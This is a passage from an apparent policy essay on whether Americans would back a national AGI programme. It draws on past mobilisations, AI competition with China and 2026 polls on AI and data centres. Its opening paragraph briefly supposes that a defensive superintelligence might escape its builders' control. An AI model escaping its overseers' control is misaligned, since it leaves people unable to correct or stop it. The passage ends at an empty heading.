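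Aschenbrenner's answer is that superintelligence should first be used to defend against new weapons, including those that rivals build with their own AI. A halt at home wouldn't stop those rivals, whereas a lockdown does slow an epidemic locally. On this view, the AI programme is like a vaccine. But unlike a Covid vaccine, which could not cause Covid, a defensive superintelligence might escape its builders' control and become the danger it was meant to prevent. And many Americans refused even a vaccine that had shown about 95% efficacy in trials. The Supreme Court blocked the Biden administration's rule that large employers must require vaccination or regular tests.

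So far, events fit the comparison only in part. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the forecasts with events up to May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true or were on course. Most of the political steps had not happened, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach called the political verdict provisional, but if rising capability were enough to produce political agreement, there should have been more sign of it by then.

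### Three calls that did not produce mobilisation

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supporting Israel in a war. The next month President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan for the country to meet all its own energy needs by 1980. He invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Queues at petrol stations made the danger obvious, and few politicians opposed the aim.

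The missing condition was a feasible plan. Nobody knew how to replace about a third of the country's oil in seven years, and in 1975 President Ford set a weaker goal for 1985 instead. Americans were also unwilling to pay more for energy. Congress kept price controls on domestic oil, which encouraged people to use it and gave companies less reason to drill. Arab producers lifted the embargo in March 1974, and by 1977 imports supplied nearly half of the country's oil.

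In April 1977 President Carter said the country's effort to save energy would be the "moral equivalent of war". His plan was more practical than Nixon's, and Congress gave him a new Department of Energy to run it, but he did not win acceptance of its costs. He wanted to raise the price of oil with a tax on crude and to add a petrol tax if people did not cut their use. Congress removed both taxes before it passed the rest of the plan in 1978. There was no oil embargo at the time, so Carter was asking voters to pay immediately for protection against a future shortage.

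The shortage came in 1979, when the revolution in Iran set off the second oil shock. The shock led to more action than Carter's speech had. Congress created a corporation to make fuel from coal and shale, but it closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the danger had passed.

Climate campaigners have asked for more than either president did. The Green New Deal, a resolution Democrats introduced in Congress in 2019, called for a mobilisation on a scale not seen since the Second World War and the New Deal. When Republican leaders forced a Senate vote on it, no senator voted in favour, and most Democrats voted "present".

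Agreement between the parties was the condition most clearly missing. In 2022 Democrats passed a climate law on their own. They estimated its energy and climate spending at $369 billion over ten years, or about 0.15% of GDP a year. A Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits in 2025, even though the law relied mainly on subsidies and so required few people to give anything up.

Wilson ends his book by suggesting that the lessons of war production could help with climate change. Duncan doubts it because the wartime economy had one overriding purpose, while a peacetime economy has to meet many conflicting wants. The Congressional Research Service made much the same argument against a Manhattan Project for energy.

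| Condition | War production | Covid response | Project Independence | Carter's energy plan | Climate mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal looks feasible | Yes | Yes for closures, doubtful for a quick vaccine | No | Mostly | Disputed |
| Delay looks dangerous | Disputed, then yes after Pearl Harbor | Yes | Only during the embargo | Not until 1979 | Mainly to Democrats |
| Leaders agree | Barely, then yes | Yes at first | On the aim only | No | No |
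| The public supports or tolerates it | If necessary, then yes | Yes at first | Yes | Not its costs | Divided by party |
| The costs fall where people accept them | Mostly, with many strikes | For a few weeks | No | No | No |
| An institution has money and authority | Fully from 1943 | Yes | Weakly | Partly | No |

These scores are judgements made in hindsight, and another reader could change several of them, but two patterns would probably remain. People did not accept the burdens in any of the three failures. Agreement among leaders also matters less for a large programme than for an all-out one. The United States spent 5% of its GDP on defence, more than ten times Apollo's peak share, even though the House nearly let draftees go home that year.

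### Why the list of successes misleads

Anyone who predicts an AI mobilisation can cite the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, war production and the Covid vaccines, which are easy to remember because they worked. Nixon invoked the bomb and the Moon landing when he called for national efforts on energy and, in 1971, on curing cancer. His comparisons showed how much he wanted a mobilisation, but they did not make one more likely.

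A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose leaders compare 20 problems with a war, and four of those comparisons lead to a mobilisation. If writers remember all four successes but only two of the 16 failures, their list of six cases has a success rate of 67%, while the true rate is 20%.

The early warnings that people cite are also a biased sample. Aschenbrenner points to Leo Szilard, whose early warnings about the atomic bomb proved right. But Eliezer Yudkowsky was just as alarmed about nanotechnological weapons in 1999, and hardly anyone now cites that warning as a reason to trust early alarms. Both correct and mistaken warnings can be ignored at first, so being ignored doesn't show that a warning is right.

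The three failures described here are also famous, so they cannot be used to estimate the true rate. A fair count would start with the alarms, such as every speech in which a president compared a problem to a war, and check what Congress did about each one. It would have to include alarms that faded within weeks and smaller efforts that succeeded without anyone calling them a mobilisation.

People also remember the successes too simply. The Naval History and Heritage Command says it is "mythology" that Americans rallied after Pearl Harbor and muddled through to victory in the factories. It accepts that patriotism was essential, but traces the economic victory to planning that the Army and Navy began in 1920. Someone who remembers only the attack will expect a shock to be enough and overlook the two decades of preparation that let the government use it.

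## Can fear of a rival country create agreement on AI?

Pearl Harbor united Americans against a country that had just attacked them. Supporters of the race argument think competition with China could unite people behind AI without an attack. Governments have reacted to a rival's AI several times since 1982, mostly with research programmes and trade rules that cost far less than a mobilisation. Officials, companies and legislators made nearly all of these decisions, with little involvement from voters.

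### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop "Fifth Generation" computers, which were meant to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts, using many processors at once. Japanese companies had recently won large shares of the world markets for cars and memory chips, and American and British officials feared that computers would be next. The United States and Britain started their own programmes in 1983.

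| Programme | Years | Cost to the government | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | More than $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | About £200 million, plus £150 million from industry | Products that British computer companies could sell |

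The Japanese figure comes from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), and the American one from the defence website War on the Rocks. If both are right, the United States spent more than twice as much on its response as Japan spent on the project that prompted it.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the American programme, proposed a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles around an aircraft carrier. These were meant to appeal to the Army, the Air Force and the Navy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. The plan's summary does not mention Japan, but supporters cited the Japanese project when they asked Congress for money. Even so, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to promise specific machines. The Good Science Project attributes much of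 his success in Washington to his willingness to make such promises, which his colleague Robert Kahn thought unwise because research was so uncertain.

A study from the 1980s, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) has put online, reported "almost unanimous agreement" among American experts that the United States must keep its technical lead in computing for national security. Yet the $150 million that DARPA planned to spend in 1986 was only about 0.003% of GDP, less than a hundredth of Apollo's share in its most expensive year.

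By 1984, American companies had begun to pool their research in consortia, and that year Congress reduced the antitrust penalties such partnerships could face. That law is still in force, but Strategic Computing collapsed after ten years without producing the machine intelligence it had promised. Levin and Maas think DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would require.

In Britain the political parties agreed on a response, but it brought no new money. Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, shows that Labour and Liberal members of the House of Lords welcomed the Alvey programme and complained that the government had taken eight months to approve it. The minister, Lord Trefgarne, told them that Japan was making "a major national initiative" and that Britain had to respond. But three departments had to find the government's £200 million by spending less on other things.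 The sum was also about £34 million less than the Alvey committee had recommended, because ministers refused to pay more than half the cost of any industrial project.

The Japanese threat turned out to be smaller than either country had feared. As the project was ending, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", though he considered that an unfair test of basic research. The project did train hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a New York Times article reproduced by Watkins.

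In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argued that the Japanese project was never meant to make the country's industry more competitive. By then critics were attacking the project for its lack of commercial results, so this was a convenient defence. But if it is true, the United States and Britain were reacting to a threat that the project was not designed to pose.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

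In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On 8 July that year the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

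The dates only partly support Lee's account. The plan came six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, which is very little time to write a national strategy. The match against Lee Sedol came early enough to matter, but so did other events. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes how the Obama administration began work on a federal AI policy in 2016, so Chinese officials also had an American strategy to respond to. Chinese websites also did not show the Ke Jie match live, reportedly on official orders, which a government would not give if it wanted to use the match to rally the public. AlphaGo may have helped Chinese officials who already wanted such a plan, as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest, but the timing can't show that it caused the plan.

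China's plan set targets for the whole country, and ministries and local governments spent their own money pursuing them. The plan has already lasted about as long as the Fifth Generation project did, and it runs until 2030. The Chinese government didn't need to win an election to adopt it, so the plan is poor evidence about how voters react to a rival.

The plan did not lead the United States to start a crash programme. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, the first Trump administration abandoned the Obama administration's work on a broad policy and concentrated on military AI and cyber-security. In 2018 Congress created a commission to study AI and national security.

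### DeepSeek and talk of another Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an AI model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests and cost far less to use. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded on Apple's and Google's app stores. A week after the release, the American chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

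Some of the measures that people associate with the panic came before the fall in Nvidia's shares, so they could not have been a response to it. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January. Two days later, Trump ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

The most direct responses were restrictions. Texas, New York and several other states banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks. In April the US government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but by July it was promising to grant the licences. That month the White House also published an AI Action Plan that described AI as a race. Congress created NASA within a year of Sputnik but set up nothing comparable in the year after R1.

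One reason is that American companies were already spending heavily on AI. R1 was also hard to use as an argument for a huge public programme, because what alarmed people was how little it seemed to have cost.

Invoking the rivalry with China still helped get things done in Washington. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described this as an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that the big AI companies had used national security arguments when advising the government on the Action Plan. It argued that this is a clear case of securitisation, which turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival.

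Fear of China has helped win government funding for technology before. A Democratic congressional aide told Vox (2021) that using China as a threat was the best way to pass a progressive agenda. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with votes from both parties, providing about $53 billion for the semiconductor industry. Chip shortages during the pandemic and the promise of factory jobs also helped the bill pass.

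Critics doubt that China is racing towards AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites critics including the journalist Garrison Lovely, who accused "China hawks" of manufacturing an AI arms race the day after the US-China commissioners called for an AGI programme. A false alarm can still prompt a government to act while people believe it, as Japan's project did, but the response becomes harder to defend when the threat fails to appear.

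### How much Americans want to lead

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half consider it very important. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

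| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead (43% to 30%) but less likely to consider American leadership very important. The race argument implies the opposite pattern, in which people who think China is ahead are the most anxious to catch up. Among all adults, 36% thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was. These comparisons between groups do not show how the two beliefs are related in individuals, but they do show that a widespread belief that the country is behind has not produced widespread urgency.

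An earlier survey seems to show stronger support. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public seemed to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. That conclusion is too strong, since respondents did not have to rank AI against other issues.

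Concern about China ranks much lower when respondents also have to consider other problems. In July 2026, Third Way, a centre-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters about a list of concerns that included online predators, the cost of living and terrorism. China overtaking the United States as the dominant economic power came last (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). The item was about the whole economy, not just AI, but if voters cared about AI mainly because of China, one would expect China to rank higher.

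RAND also found that people who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. So some of the public's desire for America to lead may come from interest in the technology, and might exist even without a rival.

### Speed or safety rules?

People can say they want their country to lead in AI without giving anything up, so questions that make them choose are more useful. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that studies America's technological competition with other countries, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. Only 9% wanted AI developed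 as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of respondents gave both answers. These respondents may have thought the country could slow down and still be ahead. The question about speed didn't mention China or the possibility of anyone overtaking the United States.

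*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter regulation of AI, even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it. A year earlier, the same polling company, Change Research, had found that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

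Polls by interested groups give similar results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters arguments for and against regulation, and 78% chose mandatory safety standards while 8% chose no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its choice of arguments deserves some suspicion. TechNet, which represents technology companies, found in November 2025 that almost 70% of voters worried about other countries moving faster on AI. These results are compatible because a voter can worry about China and still want rules.

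None of these polls describes what losing the lead would mean. Voters might accept faster and riskier AI development if they thought the alternative was a Chinese superintelligence that could disable American weapons. Similarly, many Americans in 1941 would accept war only as a last resort.

### Does mentioning China change minds?

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers randomly assign some people to read about China, then ask everyone how much they support spending on AI or regulating it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on support for civilian AI programmes, but three tests come fairly close.

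The closest to AI comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. In 2018 it surveyed about 2,000 American adults, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles:

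- One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- One warned that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The call to stay ahead did little to change opinions. Musk's warning lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, and Hawking's had no clear effect. But the control group had also read about a race with China, so the experiment measured only the effect of the extra arguments. Mentioning China could itself have had a large effect that the experiment could not detect.

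In April 2021, Vox and the polling group Data for Progress tested support for research in general. They told half of 1,138 likely voters that public investment in science and technology would help the country stay ahead of China, and told the other half that it would help the country stay ahead of Europe. Support for more investment was 66% in the first group and 67% in the second. With about 570 people in each group, the poll could easily have missed a difference of up to five points. Both groups were told about a rival, so the poll can't show whether mentioning one affects support.

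In a third test, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found a much larger change. It asked people about the speed of AI development before and after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader.

| Preference | Before considering China | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Policies that allow or encourage rapid development | 19% | 33% |

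The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. If the change is real and lasting, the race argument could make a lopsided issue contested. However, everyone saw the questions in the same order, and some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what change the pollster was looking for. Respondents also didn't hear the other side reply, which they would in an election campaign. Even under those conditions, more people wanted limits than speed.

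In experiments on foreign policy more broadly, warnings about Chinese power have raised support among Democrats and Republicans for military spending, limits on trade and help for strategic industries, though results differ on whether opinion in the two parties shifts together. Such warnings could plausibly raise support for public spending on AI too, but also for restrictions on who may sell AI or chips to China.

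### Why agreement about China doesn't settle what to do

Four quite different policies can follow from the same fear.

| Policy | How fear of China supports it | Likely effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Build faster | The first country to succeed may gain a decisive advantage | Speeds up American work |
| Export controls | China needs advanced chips designed in the United States | Slows Chinese work, but costs American companies sales |
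| Security rules | China may steal AI that it cannot build | Slows American work somewhat, since checks take time |
| Treaty | Neither country wants to slow down alone | Slows both |

A government can combine some of these policies. The commissioners who proposed an AGI programme, for example, also worried about Chinese access to American technology. But money and political effort are limited, and supporters of one policy may oppose another. People who all wanted to beat China disagreed over whether to sell it the H20 chip. Some argued that sales would strengthen Chinese AI, while others argued that a refusal would push Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

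Restrictions are probably the easiest of these policies for voters to support, because they directly cost few voters money. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to adversaries such as China. Among all voters, 14% disagreed. An export ban requires no new power stations or higher taxes, so support for one is weak evidence that voters would accept a building programme.

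People don't necessarily see competition and cooperation as opposites either. In GovAI's experiment, answers about investing in military AI were almost unrelated to answers about cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05. Governments have also considered doing both. During the 1983 debate on Alvey, the Liberal peer Lord Avebury suggested that Britain's own programme would give it something to offer Japan in joint research. Trefgarne replied that the government had no such plans, but he did not rule it out.

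Fear of restrictions that bind only their own country can lead people to support a treaty. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated its own companies. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, and Engagious was testing arguments for safety rules, but the reasoning makes sense, because rules that also bind China could address the objection that China would ignore American ones.

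In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. It would therefore be hard to win public support for a treaty that relied on China's word. A treaty with inspections might get more support, provided that inspectors could find hidden data centres or tell what known ones were being used for.

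## What does the American public want from AI policy?

Large majorities of Americans want AI policy to put safeguards ahead of speed. How much they care is harder to say, because the share of people who treated AI or its data centres as important in 2026 surveys ranged from under 1% to 57%, depending on the question.

### How important is AI to voters?

Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem gives the lowest figure. The results have no separate category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", and Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) shows that fewer than 0.5% of respondents named it in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when 1% did. In the July survey of 1,200 adults, that means fewer than six people. The figure was 1% again in September.

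Some concern about AI may be counted in other categories. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs", and someone who blames a data centre for higher electricity prices might answer "the cost of living". Only 1% named unemployment in July, so that category can't include much concern about AI, but the 11% who named the cost of living could include more.

Poll results also depend heavily on how many answers the pollster asks for. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) describes a December 2025 survey that let 1,146 adults name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. Immigration came up in 44% of responses and health care in 41%. A month later, Gallup's figures were 10% for immigration and 5% for health care. Gallup also accepts more than one answer, but people gave only about 1.4 on average. AI was not among the leading answers in either survey.

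Polls that ask about a fixed list of issues can't measure concern about issues left off the list. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) describes Pew's April survey of 5,103 adults, which asked about 13 national problems but not AI. Unemployment was on the list, and 36% called it a very big problem, up 11 points from early 2025.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote that autumn. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy (84%).

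The highest figures come from questions about whether AI played a part in a decision. In NBC's exit poll from the November midterms, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

A single voter can give answers across much of this range without changing her mind. Suppose she cares most about prices, then corruption, health care and schools, with AI fifth. If Gallup asks for the most important problem, she says "prices". If AP-NORC asks for five priorities, she includes AI. If Pew asks about AI separately, she may well call it very important, and after the election she may tell an exit pollster that it was a major factor.

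The wording of a question can also change poll results. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split randomly into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of that whole half, 33% said "a lot" or "some".

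OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. But it sponsored both halves of the survey, so its sponsorship can't explain the 24-point gap between them. Neither number is clearly correct. A direct question encourages people to say data centres have some influence, while a yes-or-no question makes it easy to dismiss a minor one.

| Survey in 2026 | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
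| Gallup, July | Most important problem, in your own words | Under 0.5% named technology |
| TrueDot, October | Most important of 15 issues in your vote | 3% chose data centres |
| NBC exit poll, November | Crucial to your vote | 23% for AI and data centres |
| TrueDot, October | Influenced your vote "a lot" or "some", after a yes-or-no question | 33% for data centres |
| Pew Research Center, October | Very important to your vote | 44% for AI |
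| NBC exit poll, November | Crucial or a major factor | 56% for AI and data centres |
| TrueDot, October | Influenced your vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | 57% for data centres |

### One exit poll with many names

Several news organisations published very similar exit-poll results in November, which makes the findings look better confirmed than they are. ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News, MS NOW and NBC all used the same survey, the Voter Poll, according to SSRS (2026), the research company that ran it. Lundry reports that NBC and CBS both found 76% of voters opposed to a data centre in their community, and that the AP found about three-quarters. Lundry counts these as three Election Day surveys, but they are almost certainly three reports of the same interviews.

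The survey questioned about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), so chance has little effect on the national figures. SSRS matched people to official voter rolls or interviewed them as they left polling places, and it reached them by post, phone, text message, online panels and in person. A badly worded question would still skew the results, and in the same way for every network. The networks wrote the previous year's questionnaire together, according to SSRS (2025).

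NBC and the AP reported consistent results from the same survey. Lundry sets NBC's 56% beside the AP's finding that about one voter in four called AI data centres "crucial", but the 56% also includes everyone who chose "major". NBC's figure for "crucial" alone was 23%.

It is less clear what those voters had in mind, because sources describe the item differently. Lundry calls it "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls it "AI data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. If most of these voters were thinking about buildings and electricity, the 56% is weak evidence of how much they care about the rest of AI policy.

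Other issues came well ahead of AI. In NBC's figures, voters most often called government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) a crucial or major factor, followed by the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). In early results from CBS News (2026), voters who had to pick a single issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

### Safeguards before speed

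Polls on whether to develop AI quickly or carefully agree much more closely. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 wanted AI developed carefully, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

In a May 2026 Fox poll, 80% of voters said AI regulation should give priority to protecting the public, while 19% said it should give priority to promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Protecting the public was the choice of 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans, a very small gap for a question about regulation. About three-quarters of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to act.

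The May question made caution an easy choice, since hardly anyone objects to protecting the public. The December question mentioned a possible downside, falling behind China, and the result was about the same. But people who call something urgent in a survey may still not base their vote on it, and the evidence about salience suggests that most of this 80% would not.

Voters agree much less about who should provide the safeguards. In December, when they had to choose one regulator, 28% picked the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Fox asked about each regulator separately in May, just over half said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, just over half said the same of the federal government, and 39% said the same of the states. A bill that gave the job to one institution could therefore disappoint most voters, even though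 nearly all of them would be pleased by a politician's promise of safeguards.

In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Large majorities believed that AI companies promote the technology to gain power and to replace workers.

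The parties also disagree about international coordination. In Fox's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Respondents overall split 51% to 49%.

### Do Americans think AI is harmful?

Most Americans think AI is bad for society, though by a smaller margin than they support safeguards. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 found that 57% of adults thought it was bad and 42% thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Strong opinions were mostly negative, with 17% calling it extremely bad and 2% extremely good. People were more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, which 50% called good and 49% bad.

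In the November exit poll, most voters also saw AI doing more harm than good. People sometimes quote about two-thirds instead of 57% for the share who expect harm. The gap could come from differences in wording or in who was interviewed, since "more harm than good" is not quite the same as "bad for society", and voters are not a cross-section of all adults. The higher figure could also come from a different question. In the October poll, about two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States, and 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. In the May CBS survey, two-thirds doubted the government. The 57% is the better figure for general harm because its question is known.

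The October poll also asked about particular dangers:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share of adults who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

About as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%). Someone who believed that the risk of extinction was high and avoidable would have good reason to rank AI above inflation. Hardly anyone does so in Gallup's open question, so many of the people who reported a high risk were probably expressing unease more than a settled belief.

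Republicans and Democrats may be moving apart. In a June 2025 Pew survey, cited in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. President Trump had by then called warnings about AI a "hoax", so John Zaller's account of public opinion would predict such a split. However, the questions were different, and Republicans could be just as concerned as Democrats while seeing more benefits.

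AI also matters more to Democrats than to Republicans when they decide how to vote. In Pew's election survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called it very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. The Trump administration wants AI built quickly, so this fits Christopher Wlezien's theory that an issue matters most to people who dislike current policy. But much of the gap may come from Democrats being out of power. Democratic voters rated 12 of the 16 issues as more important than Republican voters did, and the share of them who called the economy very important had risen by 23 points since 2022, when their party held the presidency.

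Young adults are more likely than older adults to think AI is bad for society, but less likely to call regulation urgent. In October, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Fox's May poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over, and 66% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. One possible explanation is that some young people dislike AI but don't want the government in charge of it. In Fox's December survey, younger voters tended to prefer that the technology industry police itself.

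### Why people oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres grows as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll reported by Lundry, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

In the October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so even national tolerance is doubtful. Stockton's results cover only New Jersey, where a fifth of voters took neither side on the national question. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, though, a government could have a permissive consensus for a national building programme and still face majority opposition at every site.

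Politicians have little to gain from supporting a local data centre. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who did so and only 8% liked them. Among Democratic voters, the split was 75% to 5%. Republican voters were more indifferent, with 44% disliking such leaders, 14% liking them and 42% not minding either way.

People give different reasons when they choose from a list than when they answer in their own words. In TrueDot's survey, which used a list, the most common worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described by its researchers in Talking Points Memo (2026), people answered in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and only 10% utility costs.

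Many people therefore say they worry about bills when a pollster suggests it, but bills are not always what they think of first. Similar shares cited distrust of AI in both surveys, which suggests that most opposition to data centres is not directly about AI. Still, CBS News found that voters who expected AI to harm society opposed a data centre near them, while those who expected it to help were more open to one.

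### An AI election or an affordability election?

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters chose restrictions in nearly all the local ballot measures about data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote that "fierce pushback to data centers" had helped Democrats win important races. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio", and Gina Hinojosa beat the governor of Texas after promising to halt approvals for new data centres.

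Lundry answers that this was "an affordability election", and that data centres were a part of it people could see and vote against, as they could not with grocery prices. Other reports on the exit poll support his view of the main cause. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) emphasises inflation and corruption. In Texas, about three-quarters of voters who said inflation had caused them severe hardship backed the Democratic Senate candidate. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' victory mainly to economic frustration and opposition to Trump.

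The best evidence that data centres moved votes separately comes from the August survey. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting plans after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, so the difference does not seem to arise only because more Democrats oppose data centres.

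A link in one survey cannot show which opinion came first. Some voters may have turned to Democrats because of data centres, while others may have picked up their dislike of data centres from Democrats they already supported. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, according to CBS News, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, which suggests the effect was limited.

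The free-market Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that the local measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot, and that many of them were in Ohio. That makes them a poor guide to national opinion on AI. Earlier in the year, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, had predicted that AI would be "background music" in the campaign, making people more anxious about the economy without dominating the debate. Because he made this forecast before the election, it deserves more weight than explanations offered afterward, and it fits the exit poll fairly well.

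Lundry is probably right about why Democrats won, but what would calm voters down depends on whether they are angry about bills or about AI. Developers could reduce anger about bills by paying for their own power stations and grid connections, but cheaper electricity would do little to reduce anger about AI. Some voters might also want a say over a project even if it cost them nothing. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

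### Did the Hugging Face break-in change opinion?

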